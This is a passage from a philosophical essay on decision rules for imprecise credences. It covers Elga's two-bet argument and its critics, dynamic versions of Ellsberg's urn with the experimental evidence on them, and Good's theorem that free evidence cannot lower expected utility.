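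This exception does not cover Elga's case, because Sally knows from the start that both bets are coming. She can see before refusing either bet that refusing both would leave her 5 worse off than taking both. A weaker requirement, that people should avoid foreseeable losses of this kind, would be enough for Elga's argument and is much harder to reject than Retrospective Rationality in its general form.

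The demand can also guide someone in the middle of a series. If Sally has refused Bet A, it clearly requires her to take Bet B. The better complaint is that it gives a bad reason for doing so. Suppose a traveller turned down a cheap train this morning and must now choose between an expensive bus and staying at home. If the bus isn't otherwise worth the fare, having turned down the train doesn't make it so. Likewise, the lost 5 seems to have no bearing on whether Bet B is a good gamble.

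If that is right, Sally has a defence for her second refusal. Her first refusal needs a different defence, since the sure 5 was still available when she made it. She could say that after refusing Bet A she could still take Bet B alone, which is one of the three permissible plans. But this defence is good only if she had some reason to think she would go on to take Bet B. If she uses the non-dominated-set rule at every step, she had no such reason, because the rule would also allow her to refuse it.

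So each refusal is defensible on its own, but the two defences are in tension. The agent defends refusing Bet A by the chance that she will take Bet B, then defends refusing Bet B on the ground that she can no longer combine it with Bet A. This isn't a contradiction, and Bradley and Steele can insist that there is nothing left to criticise once every step has a defence. Levi accepted the same consequence of his own theory. But it is uncomfortable to accept when the whole sequence takes a minute and the agent foresaw it.

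Bradley himself seems to feel some of this discomfort. He writes in his 2019 paper that ending up with neither bet "seems like a mistake", and that anyone who favours imprecise credences should have something to say about the problem. He then discusses decision rules by Sarah Moss, Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud, all of which avoid it.

### Does holding Bet A change the value of Bet B?

Elga argues against the permissive rules by considering each bet by itself. Bradley and Steele object that someone's attitude to Bet B may reasonably depend on whether she already holds Bet A, and her attitude to Bet A on whether she knows Bet B is coming.

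This is obviously true for many people, even if their credences are sharp. Suppose someone is exactly 45% confident of rain and gives losses twice the weight of gains. The expected value of Bet B alone is 0.45 × 15 − 0.55 × 20 = −4.25, so they refuse it. The expected value of holding only Bet A is 0.55 × 15 − 0.45 × 20 = −0.75, and adding Bet B guarantees them a gain of 5. Bet B is therefore worth 5.75 to them if they already hold Bet A, even though they would refuse it on its own.

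Sally is different because she has no aversion to risk and each further unit of money is worth as much to her as the last. If she holds nothing, taking Bet B changes her expected gain from 0 to 25p − 10. If she holds Bet A, taking Bet B changes it from 15 − 25p to 5, also an increase of 25p − 10. So at every probability, Bet B adds the same amount whether or not she has Bet A.

The two permissive rules compare options under one probability function at a time, so they can't distinguish her two situations. Mahtani confirms that both rules leave Bet B optional in each.

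Under gamma-maximin there is a difference, because the rule compares the lowest expected gains of two options even when these come from different probability functions. A gamma-maximin Sally therefore takes Bet B if she holds Bet A and refuses it otherwise. This kind of caution is compatible with Elga's description of her preferences. He stipulates how much she values different sums of money, which rules out ordinary risk aversion but doesn't settle how she should choose when her probability functions disagree.

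Bradley and Steele's point about Bet B therefore helps an agent who uses gamma-maximin but not one who uses the permissive rules. Mahtani says in a note that Bradley and Steele raise the objection about looking ahead, but that it is not their ultimate objection to Elga. This makes sense if they want to defend the permissive rules, because they then have to deny that refusing both bets is irrational.

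The fact that holding Bet A could affect the value of Bet B also doesn't answer Elga's argument about Sally herself. Elga compared a situation in which Sally had refused Bet A with one in which she was never offered it, and she doesn't hold Bet A in either.

The contrast with risk-averse people may also explain why Elga's requirement can look too demanding. Most of us dislike risk and can easily imagine turning down either bet if it were offered alone. But a risk-averse person, like the one who minds losses more, can turn down each bet when it is offered alone, accept the pair, and still meet all of Elga's requirements. So our sympathy with people who decline single bets isn't much evidence against his premise.

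### A weaker principle

Someone who finds Retrospective Rationality too strong might look for a weaker requirement that Sally still violates. Chandler formulates one by taking Elga's premise and adding the conditions about self-knowledge that his proof for gamma-maximin requires.

Gamma-maximin therefore satisfies the weaker principle. Interval dominance, the non-dominated-set rule and E-admissibility all violate it, because they don't settle whether to accept Bet B, even for an agent with full self-knowledge.

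Chandler leaves open whether maximax, the optimistic opposite of gamma-maximin, satisfies the weaker principle, but it does. If the top of the agent's range is above 40%, Bet B has a positive expected gain there, so an agent who has refused Bet A will take Bet B. If the top is at 40% or lower, Bet B never has a positive expected gain, so refusing Bet A has an expected gain of at most 0. Bet A has an expected gain of at least 5 throughout such a range, so the agent takes it. In both cases, the agent ends up with at least one bet.

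The weaker principle therefore separates rules that determine what the agent will do about Bet B from rules that don't. An extremely cautious rule and an extremely optimistic one both pass. This suggests that Elga's bets test whether agents can predict their own choices, rather than whether they have a sensible attitude to poor evidence.

Mahtani's objection from wavering applies to all the imprecise rules that pass, because an agent who can predict their response to Bet B isn't wavering over it. She therefore doesn't need to find a separate fault in each rule, the way Elga tried to for gamma-maximin in his errata.

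But her objection doesn't refute Bradley and Steele's more radical answer. They can accept everything she says about unstable betting and still deny that a good rule must condemn refusing both bets. She answers this only with her conviction, which many readers will share, that refusing both would be foolish.

### Looking ahead and committing in advance

In July 2026, Vasco Grilo posted Elga's paper on the Effective Altruism Forum. He had a practical reason for agreeing with it. Some people argue that we are so unaware of our actions' consequences that impartial altruism gives us no reason to prefer any action over another. Grilo thinks this argument depends on imprecise credences, so the argument doesn't worry him if rational credences have to be sharp.

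Several readers replied that Elga's problem disappears if the agent looks ahead. Evan LaForge imagined a match between two teams he knew nothing about. He would turn down odds of 2 to 1 on either team alone, but he would take both bets if he knew he could have both, since he would win 2 on one and lose 1 on the other. He concluded that knowing about Bet B turns Elga's two decisions into a single choice among A, B, both and neither, and that a rational agent can rule out taking neither bet. Another commenter, simon, doubted that the problem is sequential once the agent knows the whole arrangement.

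But an agent who knows about a later choice still can't make it now. The bookmaker waits for an answer on Bet A before he asks about Bet B, so an agent who planned to take only Bet B could refuse it when the time came. LaForge considered this and answered that a rational agent doesn't change their mind without new information, and that they would plan to take only Bet B if they thought that better than taking both bets, and taking both better than taking neither.

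That describes someone with a sharp credence of 80%, whose expected gains from the three plans are 10, 5 and 0, but it doesn't describe Sally. Her expected gain from taking only Bet B could be anything from −7.5 to 10, so she doesn't rank that plan above taking neither bet, and she can refuse Bet B later without changing her mind. To hold her to the plan, LaForge would need something like resolute choice or Elga's Sequence. He partly saw this, and added in an edit that his view was close in effect to Sequence.

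Michael St Jules defended commitment with the case of Parfit's hitchhiker. You are dying of thirst in a desert, and a driver who is extremely good at reading faces will take you to town only if you can honestly say that you will pay him 1,000 when you arrive. Once you are in town, you will have no selfish reason to pay. St Jules thinks you should commit yourself to paying anyway, and that it is unfair to deny the same solution to people with imprecise credences. Grilo saw no puzzle in the case, since he would commit himself as firmly as he could because his survival depended on it.

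If Grilo accepts commitment in the desert case, he can't reject it for Sally merely because she would later be free to choose differently. But the hitchhiker's commitment saves the hitchhiker's life because the driver responds to it, whereas nobody responds to Sally's. Her commitment can help her only by changing what she does about Bet B, so merely intending to take Bet B doesn't help her if she can drop the intention without penalty.

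The agent might be able to bind herself, for example by giving a broker instructions that she can't withdraw. She would then be choosing among four plans, and every rule in Chandler's comparison that uses minimums or evaluates each function separately would forbid rejecting both bets. But Chandler points out that rationality doesn't require people to have this ability, because it doesn't govern which options are available to them. An agent who can't bind herself still has to decide about Bet B when it arrives.

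St Jules also proposed a solution that needs no commitment. If Sally refuses Bet A and can't guarantee that she will take Bet B, she might end up with neither bet, which can't happen if she takes Bet A. He compares taking Bet A with refusing it case by case. Taking it is better in some cases, and in the others neither option is better. He ignores the cases where neither is better and concludes that she should take Bet A.

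There are four cases to compare, depending on what Sally would do about Bet B after each first move.

| What Sally would do about Bet B | Gain from taking Bet A instead of refusing it | Over her range |
|---|---|---|
| Take it only if she holds Bet A | 5 | 5 |
| Take it either way | 15 − 25p | −5 to 12.5 |
| Refuse it either way | 15 − 25p | −5 to 12.5 |
| Take it only if she refused Bet A | 25 − 50p | −15 to 20 |

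The top row is the only one where every function in her representor agrees, and they all favour taking Bet A. So St Jules is right that no case clearly favours refusing it. But the non-dominated-set rule doesn't let Sally ignore the other three rows. If she thinks all four are equally likely, the average gain from taking Bet A is 15 − 25p, which is −5 when p is 80%, and the rule still permits her to refuse. His solution needs a further principle, that cases without a verdict shouldn't influence the decision. Treating those cases as ties makes this principle attractive, but they aren't ties, because a great deal may be at stake in them and Sally can't tell whether taking or refusing the bet is better.

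Grilo asked whether this solution defeats the purpose of imprecise credences, which are supposed to leave Sally free to take or refuse Bet A. St Jules answered that they leave her free when Bet A is the only bet on offer, but need not when she knows that Bet B will follow.

St Jules seems to be right on this point. Elga was looking for a rule that forbids refusing both bets but leaves the agent free when only one is available, so a rule that does this is hardly a concession to him. Nor does it make Sally behave as if she had a sharp credence. Someone with a sharp credence of 80% refuses Bet A and takes Bet B, which St Jules's solution forbids. The real problem is that the solution forbids too much, because taking only Bet B is the best plan whenever the probability of rain is above 60%, and much of Sally's range is above 60%.

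St Jules also asked why it shouldn't matter to Sally, after refusing Bet A, that refusing Bet B would complete a worse series or leave her with regrets. Grilo found it very counterintuitive that anything besides money could matter to her. Elga had the same disagreement with defenders of Plan, and St Jules and Grilo's exchange didn't settle it.

LaForge drew a practical lesson for charitable donors. A donor might worry that climate policy slows economic growth and that growth damages the climate, and so be unsure whether giving to either cause does more good than harm. If each side effect is smaller than the direct benefit of giving to the other cause, some mixture of the two is better than giving nothing, just as taking both of Elga's bets is better than taking neither. Grilo replied that people with sharp credences also have reason to spread their donations, because each extra dollar for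 one project tends to achieve less. LaForge agreed, but still thinks mixtures are more often best for people with imprecise credences.

Grilo's position was less strict than his post suggested. He told Jim Buhler that people with limited memories can't have infinitely precise probabilities, and that ranges are a fine way to show that it is unclear which of several projects does the most good. But he doesn't see what they add to a very wide probability distribution. Buhler answered that a wide distribution still has a middle, and that someone who uses one still thinks there is a right value to act on, however unsure of it they are. Someone with an imprecise credence denies that there is any such value. Both may well agree to do more research when it is clearly worth its cost, but they can disagree sharply when a funder has to decide which project to support now.

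## Ellsberg's urn opened in two steps

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a pair of choices that many people make in a way that no single probability distribution can produce, however wide it is. This suggests that a range of probabilities adds something to a single, very wide distribution, which Grilo doubted.

An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone is about to draw one ball at random, and offers two choices:

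- a bet that pays 100 if the ball is red, or a bet that pays 100 if it is black
- a bet that pays 100 if the ball is red or yellow, or a bet that pays 100 if it is black or yellow.

People commonly bet on red in the first choice and on black or yellow in the second. These are the two bets with known odds, 30 in 90 and 60 in 90. Economists call the other two bets ambiguous because their odds depend on the unknown mixture, and they call a preference for known odds ambiguity aversion.

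No sharp credence fits this pattern. Someone who prefers the bet on red to the bet on black must think red more likely than black. But both bets in the second choice pay on yellow, so someone who prefers black or yellow must think black more likely than red. Spreading one's credence over all 61 possible mixtures doesn't help, because the spread still averages to one probability for black. If that probability is exactly 1/3, the person is indifferent in both choices and might use the known odds to break the tie. Bradley cites psychological experiments against this explanation. He also points out that the pattern seems just as attractive if the urn holds 91 balls, 30 of them red. An even split of the other 61 would then make black slightly more likely than red.

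A range of probabilities easily explains the common pattern. The probability of black, b, can be anything from 0 to 2/3, while red has a probability of 1/3 under every function. In the first choice, the lowest expected gain is 33.3 for red and 0 for black. In the second, it is 33.3 for red or yellow and 66.7 for black or yellow. Gamma-maximin therefore requires the common pattern. The non-dominated-set rule and E-admissibility allow it, along with every other combination of choices.

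### A plan that does not survive the news

Now suppose the agent learns the color in two steps. If the ball is yellow, she receives 100 and the game ends. Otherwise, she learns only that it isn't yellow, and then chooses between a bet of 100 on red and a bet of 100 on black.

At the start, planning to bet on black amounts to betting on black or yellow, and planning to bet on red amounts to betting on red or yellow. Once she learns that the ball isn't yellow, generalised conditioning changes the probability of red under each function from 1/3 to (1/3) / (1/3 + b), where b is that function's initial probability of black. The new probability is 1 if the urn has no black balls and 1/3 if it has no yellow ones.

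| Bet if the ball is not yellow | Expected gain at the start | Expected gain after "not yellow" |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 66.7 | 0 to 66.7 |
| Red | 33.3 to 100 | 33.3 to 100 |

A gamma-maximin agent starts out planning to bet on black, because 66.7 is more than 33.3. After the news she bets on red, because 33.3 is more than 0. She knew from the start that she might hear this news, so she is dynamically inconsistent. (This isn't dilation, although her credence in red becomes wider, because the other possible news, that the ball is yellow, would make it exactly 0.)

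Her plan looked safe because it included a prize for yellow. Fewer black balls mean more yellow ones, so the chance of drawing one or the other is always 2/3. Once she learns that the ball isn't yellow, that prize can no longer offset the uncertainty about black, and her bet on black becomes ambiguous. Elga's two bets continue to offset each other because the agent learns nothing between them.

A myopic agent expects to bet on black but ends up betting on red. A sophisticated agent foresees the switch, so she values the whole arrangement at only 33.3 and would pay up to 33.3 at the start to be bound to bet on black. A resolute agent bets on black without needing to be bound.

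The midpoint rule can produce the same reversal. If the bet on black pays 110 instead of 100, an agent who uses this rule values the plan of betting on black at 70 and the plan of betting on red at 66.7. After the news, she values the bet on black at 36.7 and the bet on red at 66.7. The two permissive rules allow a reversal but never force one, because any function that favors black at the start also favors it afterwards.

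The conflict arises for anyone who strictly prefers the known odds in both of Ellsberg's choices, not only for those who use gamma-maximin. Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, show this by pairing the game with a second version in which yellow pays nothing. People who follow the common pattern plan to bet on red in that version and on black in the original. But once they know the ball isn't yellow, the two versions offer the same bets, so they must either break one of the plans or let a prize they can no longer win affect their choice.

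The second principle, which economists call consequentialism, is that a choice should depend only on the outcomes that are still possible. The word has a different meaning in ethics. An agent with a sharp credence who updates by conditioning satisfies both consequentialism and dynamic consistency. Hanany and Klibanoff keep dynamic consistency and give up consequentialism, so their agent behaves much like a resolute chooser. Elga's argument about Sally relies on something very close to consequentialism, so anyone who accepts it will find it hard to defend keeping the plan here. Hill (2020) argues that we don't have to choose between the two principles, because the standard treatments formalise dynamic consistency wrongly and the conflict disappears on a better formulation.

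### Making the representor rectangular

In *Recursive multiple-priors*, Epstein and Schneider (2003) keep gamma-maximin and both principles but change the representor. Each function in the urn representor has a first-step probability, that the ball isn't yellow, and a second-step probability, that it is red if it isn't yellow. A representor is rectangular if it contains every function that combines one member's first-step probability with another's second-step probability. They prove that an agent who uses gamma-maximin at every step is dynamically consistent if and only if her representor is rectangular and she updates it by generalised conditioning.

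The urn representor isn't rectangular. Both probabilities range from 1/3 to 1, but their product must be 1/3, the known chance of red. The repair adds every other combination of values in that range. The table shows the extreme cases.

| Chance of "not yellow" | Chance of red if not yellow | Red | Black | Yellow | In the original set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | yes |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | yes |
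| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 2/9 | 2/3 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |

The chance of red, which the agent knows to be 1/3, can now be anything from 1/9 to 1. The lowest expected gain from the bet on black or yellow is 0, because one function in the set makes red certain, while the lowest expected gain from the bet on red or yellow is still 33.3. The agent therefore plans from the start to bet on red, and does so when she learns that the ball isn't yellow.

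She is now consistent, but she no longer has the preference that made Ellsberg's urn interesting. In the one-step version, she would choose red or yellow over black or yellow, although she knows that 60 balls win the second bet. She would also pay no more than 11.1 for a ticket that pays 100 on red, and she would not sell one for less than 100.

The repair is less drastic if the original range is narrower, but it still makes the agent change her initial plan. Epstein and Schneider let the probability of the second color run from 1/6 to 1/2, partly because their theorem requires every function to give each color some chance. After the repair, the probability of red runs from 1/5 to 5/9. The plan of betting on black then has a lowest expected gain of 44.4, which is less than the 50 for the plan of betting on red.

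Epstein and Schneider acknowledge this drawback. They distinguish the probabilities the agent considers possible from the set that represents her preferences, which also reflects her reasoning backwards from later choices. They don't claim that she thinks the urn might contain only red balls. This distinction answers the charge that she has forgotten how many red balls there are. But the enlarged set then isn't a representor as defenders of imprecise credences understand it, because they take a representor to express what the evidence supports. The agent also behaves exactly like the sophisticated chooser who foresees her switch to red and values the game at 33.3.

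Whether a set is rectangular also depends on the order in which the agent learns things. If she first learns whether the ball is red, the original set is rectangular and the enlarged one isn't. So she would need a different set for each way someone might announce the result, even though the urn is the same.

In other problems rectangularity has no such drawback. One of Epstein and Schneider's examples is a quantity that goes up or down by one at each step, where the agent knows only that the chance of going up lies in some interval. Suppose the interval is 40% to 60% at every step, and the agent has no evidence linking the chance at one step to the chance at the next. The set should then include a function with 40% now and 60% next, and the chance of two rises in a row runs from 16% to 36%. In the urn problem the agent does have evidence connecting the steps, because she knows how many balls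 are red, and the repair discards that knowledge.

Similar restrictions appear in other models of ambiguity aversion. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, find a condition much like rectangularity for a rule that, unlike gamma-maximin, doesn't depend only on the worst case. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, study people who value a stream of consumption by working backwards from its end. They find that, under a standard assumption about preferring better outcomes, these people's aversion to ambiguity can't change as they become better off.

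### What people do in the laboratory

Dominiak, Dürsch and Lefort (2009), in *A Dynamic Ellsberg Urn Experiment*, tested the two-step problem almost exactly as described above. They gave 90 people in Mannheim a bucket of 30 table tennis balls, 10 of them yellow and the rest blue or green in unknown proportion, and paid 4 euros for each winning bet. Participants made Ellsberg's two choices, then made them again supposing the ball wasn't green. The experimenters excluded six people who reported no confidence in at least one choice, since they were probably indifferent.

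Of the remaining 84 people, 46 were averse to ambiguity, 32 were neutral and 6 sought it. Among the 46, 35 satisfied consequentialism and violated dynamic consistency, as gamma-maximin agents with the original representor would. Six did the opposite, and five violated both principles. Someone answering at random would satisfy consequentialism half of the time and dynamic consistency a quarter of the time, but the rates among people who weren't neutral were 79% and 12%, so chance doesn't explain the result. The published version, *A dynamic Ellsberg urn experiment* (Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort, 2012), reaches the same conclusion.

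These participants only had to imagine learning something. Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, gave 157 people in Rotterdam real information. They used 200 numbered cards, half odd and half even. Each half had 33 red cards and the same unknown mixture of blue and yellow. Participants chose one color to bet on if the drawn card was odd and one if it was even. Choosing blue for odd and yellow for even gave a known 67 in 200 chance of winning, compared with 66 in 200 for choosing red both times. The experimenters then revealed whether the card was odd or even, which left the chance of winning with blue or yellow unknown, and let participants choose again.

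About a third of the participants were averse to ambiguity, even though avoiding it cost them an average of 5 cents, and 42% were neutral. Among the 51 who were averse, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated consequentialism. The clearest evidence comes from the 22 averse participants who had combined blue and yellow, of whom 17 switched to red after the news and only 4 kept their original choice.

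Overall, 66% of participants were dynamically consistent, a larger share than in Mannheim. But 43 people had chosen red both times, so they had no need to change their minds later, and Bleichrodt and colleagues suspect that they were avoiding a complicated bet. If their choices are not counted as consistent, the figure drops to 39%.

Participants in Rotterdam didn't know that they would choose again, so their behavior can't show whether they would have foreseen the switch. Georgalos (2021) designed an experiment to test this. Among people who weren't neutral towards ambiguity, he classifies most as sophisticated, a few as naive (they didn't anticipate their later choices) and very few as resolute. Paying people may also matter a little, since *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, a later experiment, found slightly more myopic behavior when the choices were hypothetical.

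People may also depart from expected utility less often than Ellsberg's urn suggests. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026), in *Ever since Ellsberg*, report that individuals' choices fit expected utility equally well whether the probabilities are known or unknown. But they find more room for rival theories when the probabilities are unknown, and large differences between people.

None of this directly settles which principle a rational agent should give up, since a principle that most people break may still be a good one. In the Rotterdam experiment, more than a quarter of participants picked a combination with a lower chance of winning than another available one, and nobody concludes that this is rational. In Mannheim, 11 of the 32 people who looked like ordinary expected utility maximisers in the one-step choices violated at least one of the two principles in the two-step choices.

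An experiment is more relevant to rationality if it tests whether people stand by their choices once they understand them. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, tested this and found that some behavior reflected an incomplete understanding of the problem, but that explaining the problem further moved people towards the choices that theories of ambiguity aversion predict. They take this as evidence that people find such choices reasonable. This is some evidence that ambiguity aversion is not just a mistake, although people can endorse a mistake even after hearing it explained.

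### Three rules that forbid refusing both bets

Most philosophers who responded to Elga wanted a rule that is less cautious than gamma-maximin but still forbids refusing both of his bets. Sarah Moss, Susanna Rinard and Rohan Sud each proposed one.

On Moss's identification theory, an agent with a range of credences identifies with one function in her representor at a time and maximizes expected utility under it. She may switch to a different function, as in the example of the elderly mother, but this happens rarely, and never systematically or as a strategy. Elga's bets come seconds apart, so she will almost always use the same function for both and, since every function favors at least one bet, accept at least one.

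Rinard's view is close to Roberts's. An action is determinately permissible only if every function permits it, and determinately impermissible if none does. Some functions permit refusing Bet A and others permit refusing Bet B, but none permits refusing both, so refusing both is determinately impermissible.

Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, gives a rule that resembles the solution St Jules later proposed on the Effective Altruism Forum. He calls a series of actions admissible if at least one function in the representor ranks it at least as high as every other available series. An action is permissible under his rule, Forward Looking, if it meets two conditions:

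- It begins some admissible series.
- It isn't sequence-dominated. An action is sequence-dominated if later permissible choices could turn it into an inadmissible series, while some alternative action would lead to an admissible series whatever permissible choices came later.

In Elga's problem, the only inadmissible series is refusing both bets, so the agent must accept Bet A, for the reason St Jules gave. The rule ignores past choices, so it permits Sally the same options whether she refused Bet A or was never offered it. For a single choice, it permits the same options as E-admissibility.

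Sud's rule has some odd consequences. If the bookmaker offers Bet B first, the agent has to take Bet B instead of Bet A. Or suppose a twin who has the same credences and cares only about the agent's winnings decides about Bet B for her. The money at stake is the same, but now the agent may refuse Bet A, because the rule only requires her to consider her own later choices. Sud doesn't think this is fatal. It doesn't seem irrational to him for the twins to end up with neither bet, so he thinks it may matter that the same person makes both choices.

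Sud proves that his rule always leads to an admissible series of choices when an agent who cares only about money chooses repeatedly between two bets on a single claim. But the rule fails in more complicated cases, including one that Sud gives. Michael is on a game show, and his credence in some claim is imprecise, spanning the whole range from 0 to 1. He picks one of Doors 1 to 3, then one of Doors 4 to 6, and the doors open only after he has made both choices. In the table, the first number in each pair is what he receives if the claim is true, and the second is what he receives if it is false. The prize behind each single door is in brackets.

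| | Door 4 (4, −4) | Door 5 (−4, 4) | Door 6 (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door 1 (9, 5) | 13, 1 | 5, 9 | 11, 7 |
| Door 2 (5, 10) | 9, 6 | 1, 14 | 7, 12 |
| Door 3 (8, 7) | 12, 3 | 4, 11 | 10, 9 |

Doors 1 and 5 give Michael 5 or 9, while Doors 2 and 6 give him 7 or 12, so the first pair is certain to be worse. Doors 3 and 5 are also certain to be worse than Doors 2 and 6, as are Doors 2 and 4 than Doors 1 and 6. At the second choice, each of the three doors is best under some probability function. Door 4 is best if the claim has a probability above 75%, Door 5 if it is below 25%, and Door 6 if it is in between. Michael may therefore complete a bad pair whichever door he picks first, so looking ahead doesn't help him find a safe first move.

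Sud wrote his rule only for choices between two options, so the game show doesn't strictly refute it. But he can't see how to extend the rule to the game show, and he concludes that replacing the two bets with the six doors would repair Elga's argument. In a simpler problem, which Sud credits to Bradley, an agent has to add a small bonus to one of two bets she can't rank, then choose between the bets. The rule allows her to add the bonus to one bet and then choose the other.

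The doors aren't a problem for some rules. A gamma-maximin agent who looks ahead picks Doors 3 and 6, which guarantee at least 9. An agent who follows Moss's theory picks a pair that is best under the function she identifies with, provided that she doesn't switch functions between doors. On Rinard's view, all the bad pairs are determinately impermissible.

### Two draws from the same urn

Bradley objects to all three rules at once. In his version of Ellsberg's urn, someone draws two balls, putting the first back before drawing the second. The agent first chooses between a bet on red and a bet on black, which the first draw will decide. She then chooses between a bet on red or yellow and a bet on black or yellow, which the second draw will decide. She makes both choices before seeing either ball, so she learns nothing between them.

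He thinks a theory of imprecise credences should at least permit the common pattern here, since ambiguity aversion is one of the main reasons people give for having ranges. If each bet pays 100, the four possible series have the following expected gains.

| First bet, then second bet | Expected gain | Over the range | Best when b is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, then black or yellow | 100 | 100 | exactly 1/3 (tied) |
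| Red, then red or yellow | 133.3 − 100b | 66.7 to 133.3 | at most 1/3 |
| Black, then black or yellow | 66.7 + 100b | 66.7 to 133.3 | at least 1/3 |
| Black, then red or yellow | 100 | 100 | exactly 1/3 (tied) |

The top row shows the common pattern. An agent who uses Moss's theory can follow it with strict preferences only by identifying with a function that puts b below 1/3 for the first choice, then switching to one that puts b above 1/3 for the second. Moss allows an occasional switch, but someone who reliably prefers known odds would have to switch systematically. On Rinard's view, the pattern is determinately impermissible, because no function supports both preferences. Sud's rule doesn't support it either, because under every function with b above or below 1/3, some other series is better.

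At exactly 1/3, all four series are tied, so each rule could allow the pattern as a matter of indifference. Bradley doesn't think this is enough, because someone who really prefers known odds would still choose red if the prize for black were slightly higher, and an indifferent person would not.

Gamma-maximin passes his test, and makes the common pattern mandatory, if the agent considers each bet by itself. He believes the same is true if she looks ahead, as she must to solve Elga's problem. But an agent who looks ahead will notice that the bottom row of the table also has an expected gain of exactly 100. If she has bet on black, betting on red or yellow next protects her in expectation, because every function that lowers the chance of black in the first draw raises the chance of red or yellow in the second. Her rule therefore permits the common pattern only because of a tie.

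Suppose the bookmaker breaks the tie by adding a sure payment of 1 to each ambiguous bet. The common pattern still has an expected gain of 100, but taking both ambiguous bets now has an expected gain of 102 under every probability function. A gamma-maximin agent who looks ahead will take both, so she fails the same test of firmness that Bradley applies to the other rules.

This version also shows how close Ellsberg's problem is to Elga's. Someone who firmly prefers known odds turns down two offers in a row, although every function in her representor gives accepting both a higher expected value than refusing both. Any rule that always forbids this pair of refusals also forbids firm ambiguity aversion across the two draws. The permissive rules, applied one choice at a time, allow the refusals for the same reason that they allow her to refuse both of Elga's bets.

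Bradley suggests that defenders of the three rules might point out that Elga's bets both depend on the same event, while the urn bets depend on separate draws. This matters because an agent who refuses both of Elga's bets gives up a sure gain of 5, whereas an agent who turns down the two bonuses gives up an expected gain of 2 but, depending on the draws, may not end up worse off. A rule that forbade only sure losses could therefore forbid the first agent's choices and permit the second's. The distinction becomes less important if the bookmaker repeats the offer with the same urn, because over enough rounds the bonuses make it practically certain that the second agent would have done better to take the ambiguous bets.

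Another reply is that ambiguity aversion is irrational and a good rule needn't permit it. Bradley has no decisive argument against this, but he thinks it is awkward for someone who defends ranges, because the usual reasons for calling ambiguity aversion irrational are also reasons for having sharp credences. Moss and Rinard could answer that their case for ranges doesn't depend on Ellsberg's urn. If the stranger's bag supports a range, it does so because of what the evidence is like, whether or not anyone prefers known odds.

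The counterexample doesn't help Elga either, since no agent with a sharp credence can follow the common pattern with strict preferences. Bradley himself objects that gamma-maximin is too precise. It ranks every option, and one reason for having ranges is to leave some options unranked. If we accept unranked options, we should expect some trouble with series of choices, as with the two bets and the bonus. He therefore returns to a proposal he made with Steele, that a rule is defective if it requires an agent to take a sure loss, but not if it merely permits her to. By that standard, the permissive rules pass Elga's test, because they never require anyone to refuse both bets.

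## Paying to avoid free evidence

Elga conceded that gamma-maximin solves his two bets, but still objected that it sometimes makes an agent pay to avoid relevant information. This would be strange, since an agent can ignore information it finds useless. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, agree that gamma-maximin has this fault. They find a milder version in the permissive rules and argue that this version is acceptable.

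### Good's theorem

The theorem that makes such payments look irrational was an answer to a puzzle about probability. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the puzzle's history. In 1957, A. J. Ayer imagined someone betting on a horse called Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given everything the bettor knows about the race. If probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence, as many philosophers thought, both figures are correct. Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to base a bet on the second.

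I. J. Good replied in a three-page note in 1967. He considered an agent who can either choose now or look at free evidence and then choose from the same options. Evidence is free if getting it costs nothing and doesn't change the value of any outcome. (Learning who did it before reading *Murder on the Orient Express* isn't free, because it spoils the book.) Good proved that an agent with a sharp credence, who updates by conditioning and maximises expected utility, never lowers her expected utility by looking first.

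For each option j and each thing k that she might learn, let f(j, k) be the probability of learning k multiplied by the expected utility of j given k. If she chooses now, she has to settle on one option for every k. If she looks first, she can pick the best option for each k separately. Her expected utilities are

choosing now: max over j of [ sum over k of f(j, k) ]

looking first: sum over k of [ max over j of f(j, k) ].

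The second can't be lower than the first. The option that is best on average is still available whatever k turns out to be, and she will replace it only when another option is better. The two are equal only if some option would be best whatever she learned.

Bradley and Steele illustrate this with two urns. Urn X holds ten black marbles and urn Y holds ten white ones. Someone picks an urn by tossing a fair coin and draws a marble from it, and the agent can take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. If she doesn't know which urn it is, the bet is worth 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. If she can find out first, she will bet on X and decline on Y, so her expected gain is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5. With eight black marbles in X and two in Y, her expected gain if she can find out first is only 1.1, but that is still more than the 1 she expects otherwise. If she learns that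 the urn is Y, her expected gain drops to 0, but the theorem is only about what she expects beforehand.

Before Good, Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note that Brian Skyrms found in the Cambridge archives in 1986, and Leonard Savage had published a proof in 1954. Torsell adds the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who argued in 1931 that a bettor facing a series of gambles can expect to gain at least as much with more information as with less.

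### Evidence that widens a credence

Now suppose the agent does not know how the colors are divided between the urns. Each urn still holds ten marbles, and together they hold ten black and ten white. The coin and the bet are the same as before.

There are ten black marbles in all, so if the chance of drawing black from X is q, the chance of drawing it from Y is 1 − q. Before she learns which urn the coin picked, every function in her representor therefore gives black a probability of 0.5q + 0.5(1 − q) = 1/2. The bet is worth exactly 1, and she should take it.

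If she learns that the urn is X, the probability of black becomes q, which could be any multiple of 0.1 from 0 to 1. If she learns that it is Y, the probability becomes 1 − q, which has the same possible values. Either way, her credence in black dilates from a single number to the full range from 0 to 1, and the expected gain from the bet, which was exactly 1, could now be as low as −1 or as high as 3.

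She was uncertain about the division of the colors from the start. This made no difference to the bet because she didn't know which urn she was betting on, and a division that is bad for one urn is equally good for the other. Learning which urn it is removes this protection, much as learning that the ball wasn't yellow did in Ellsberg's problem.

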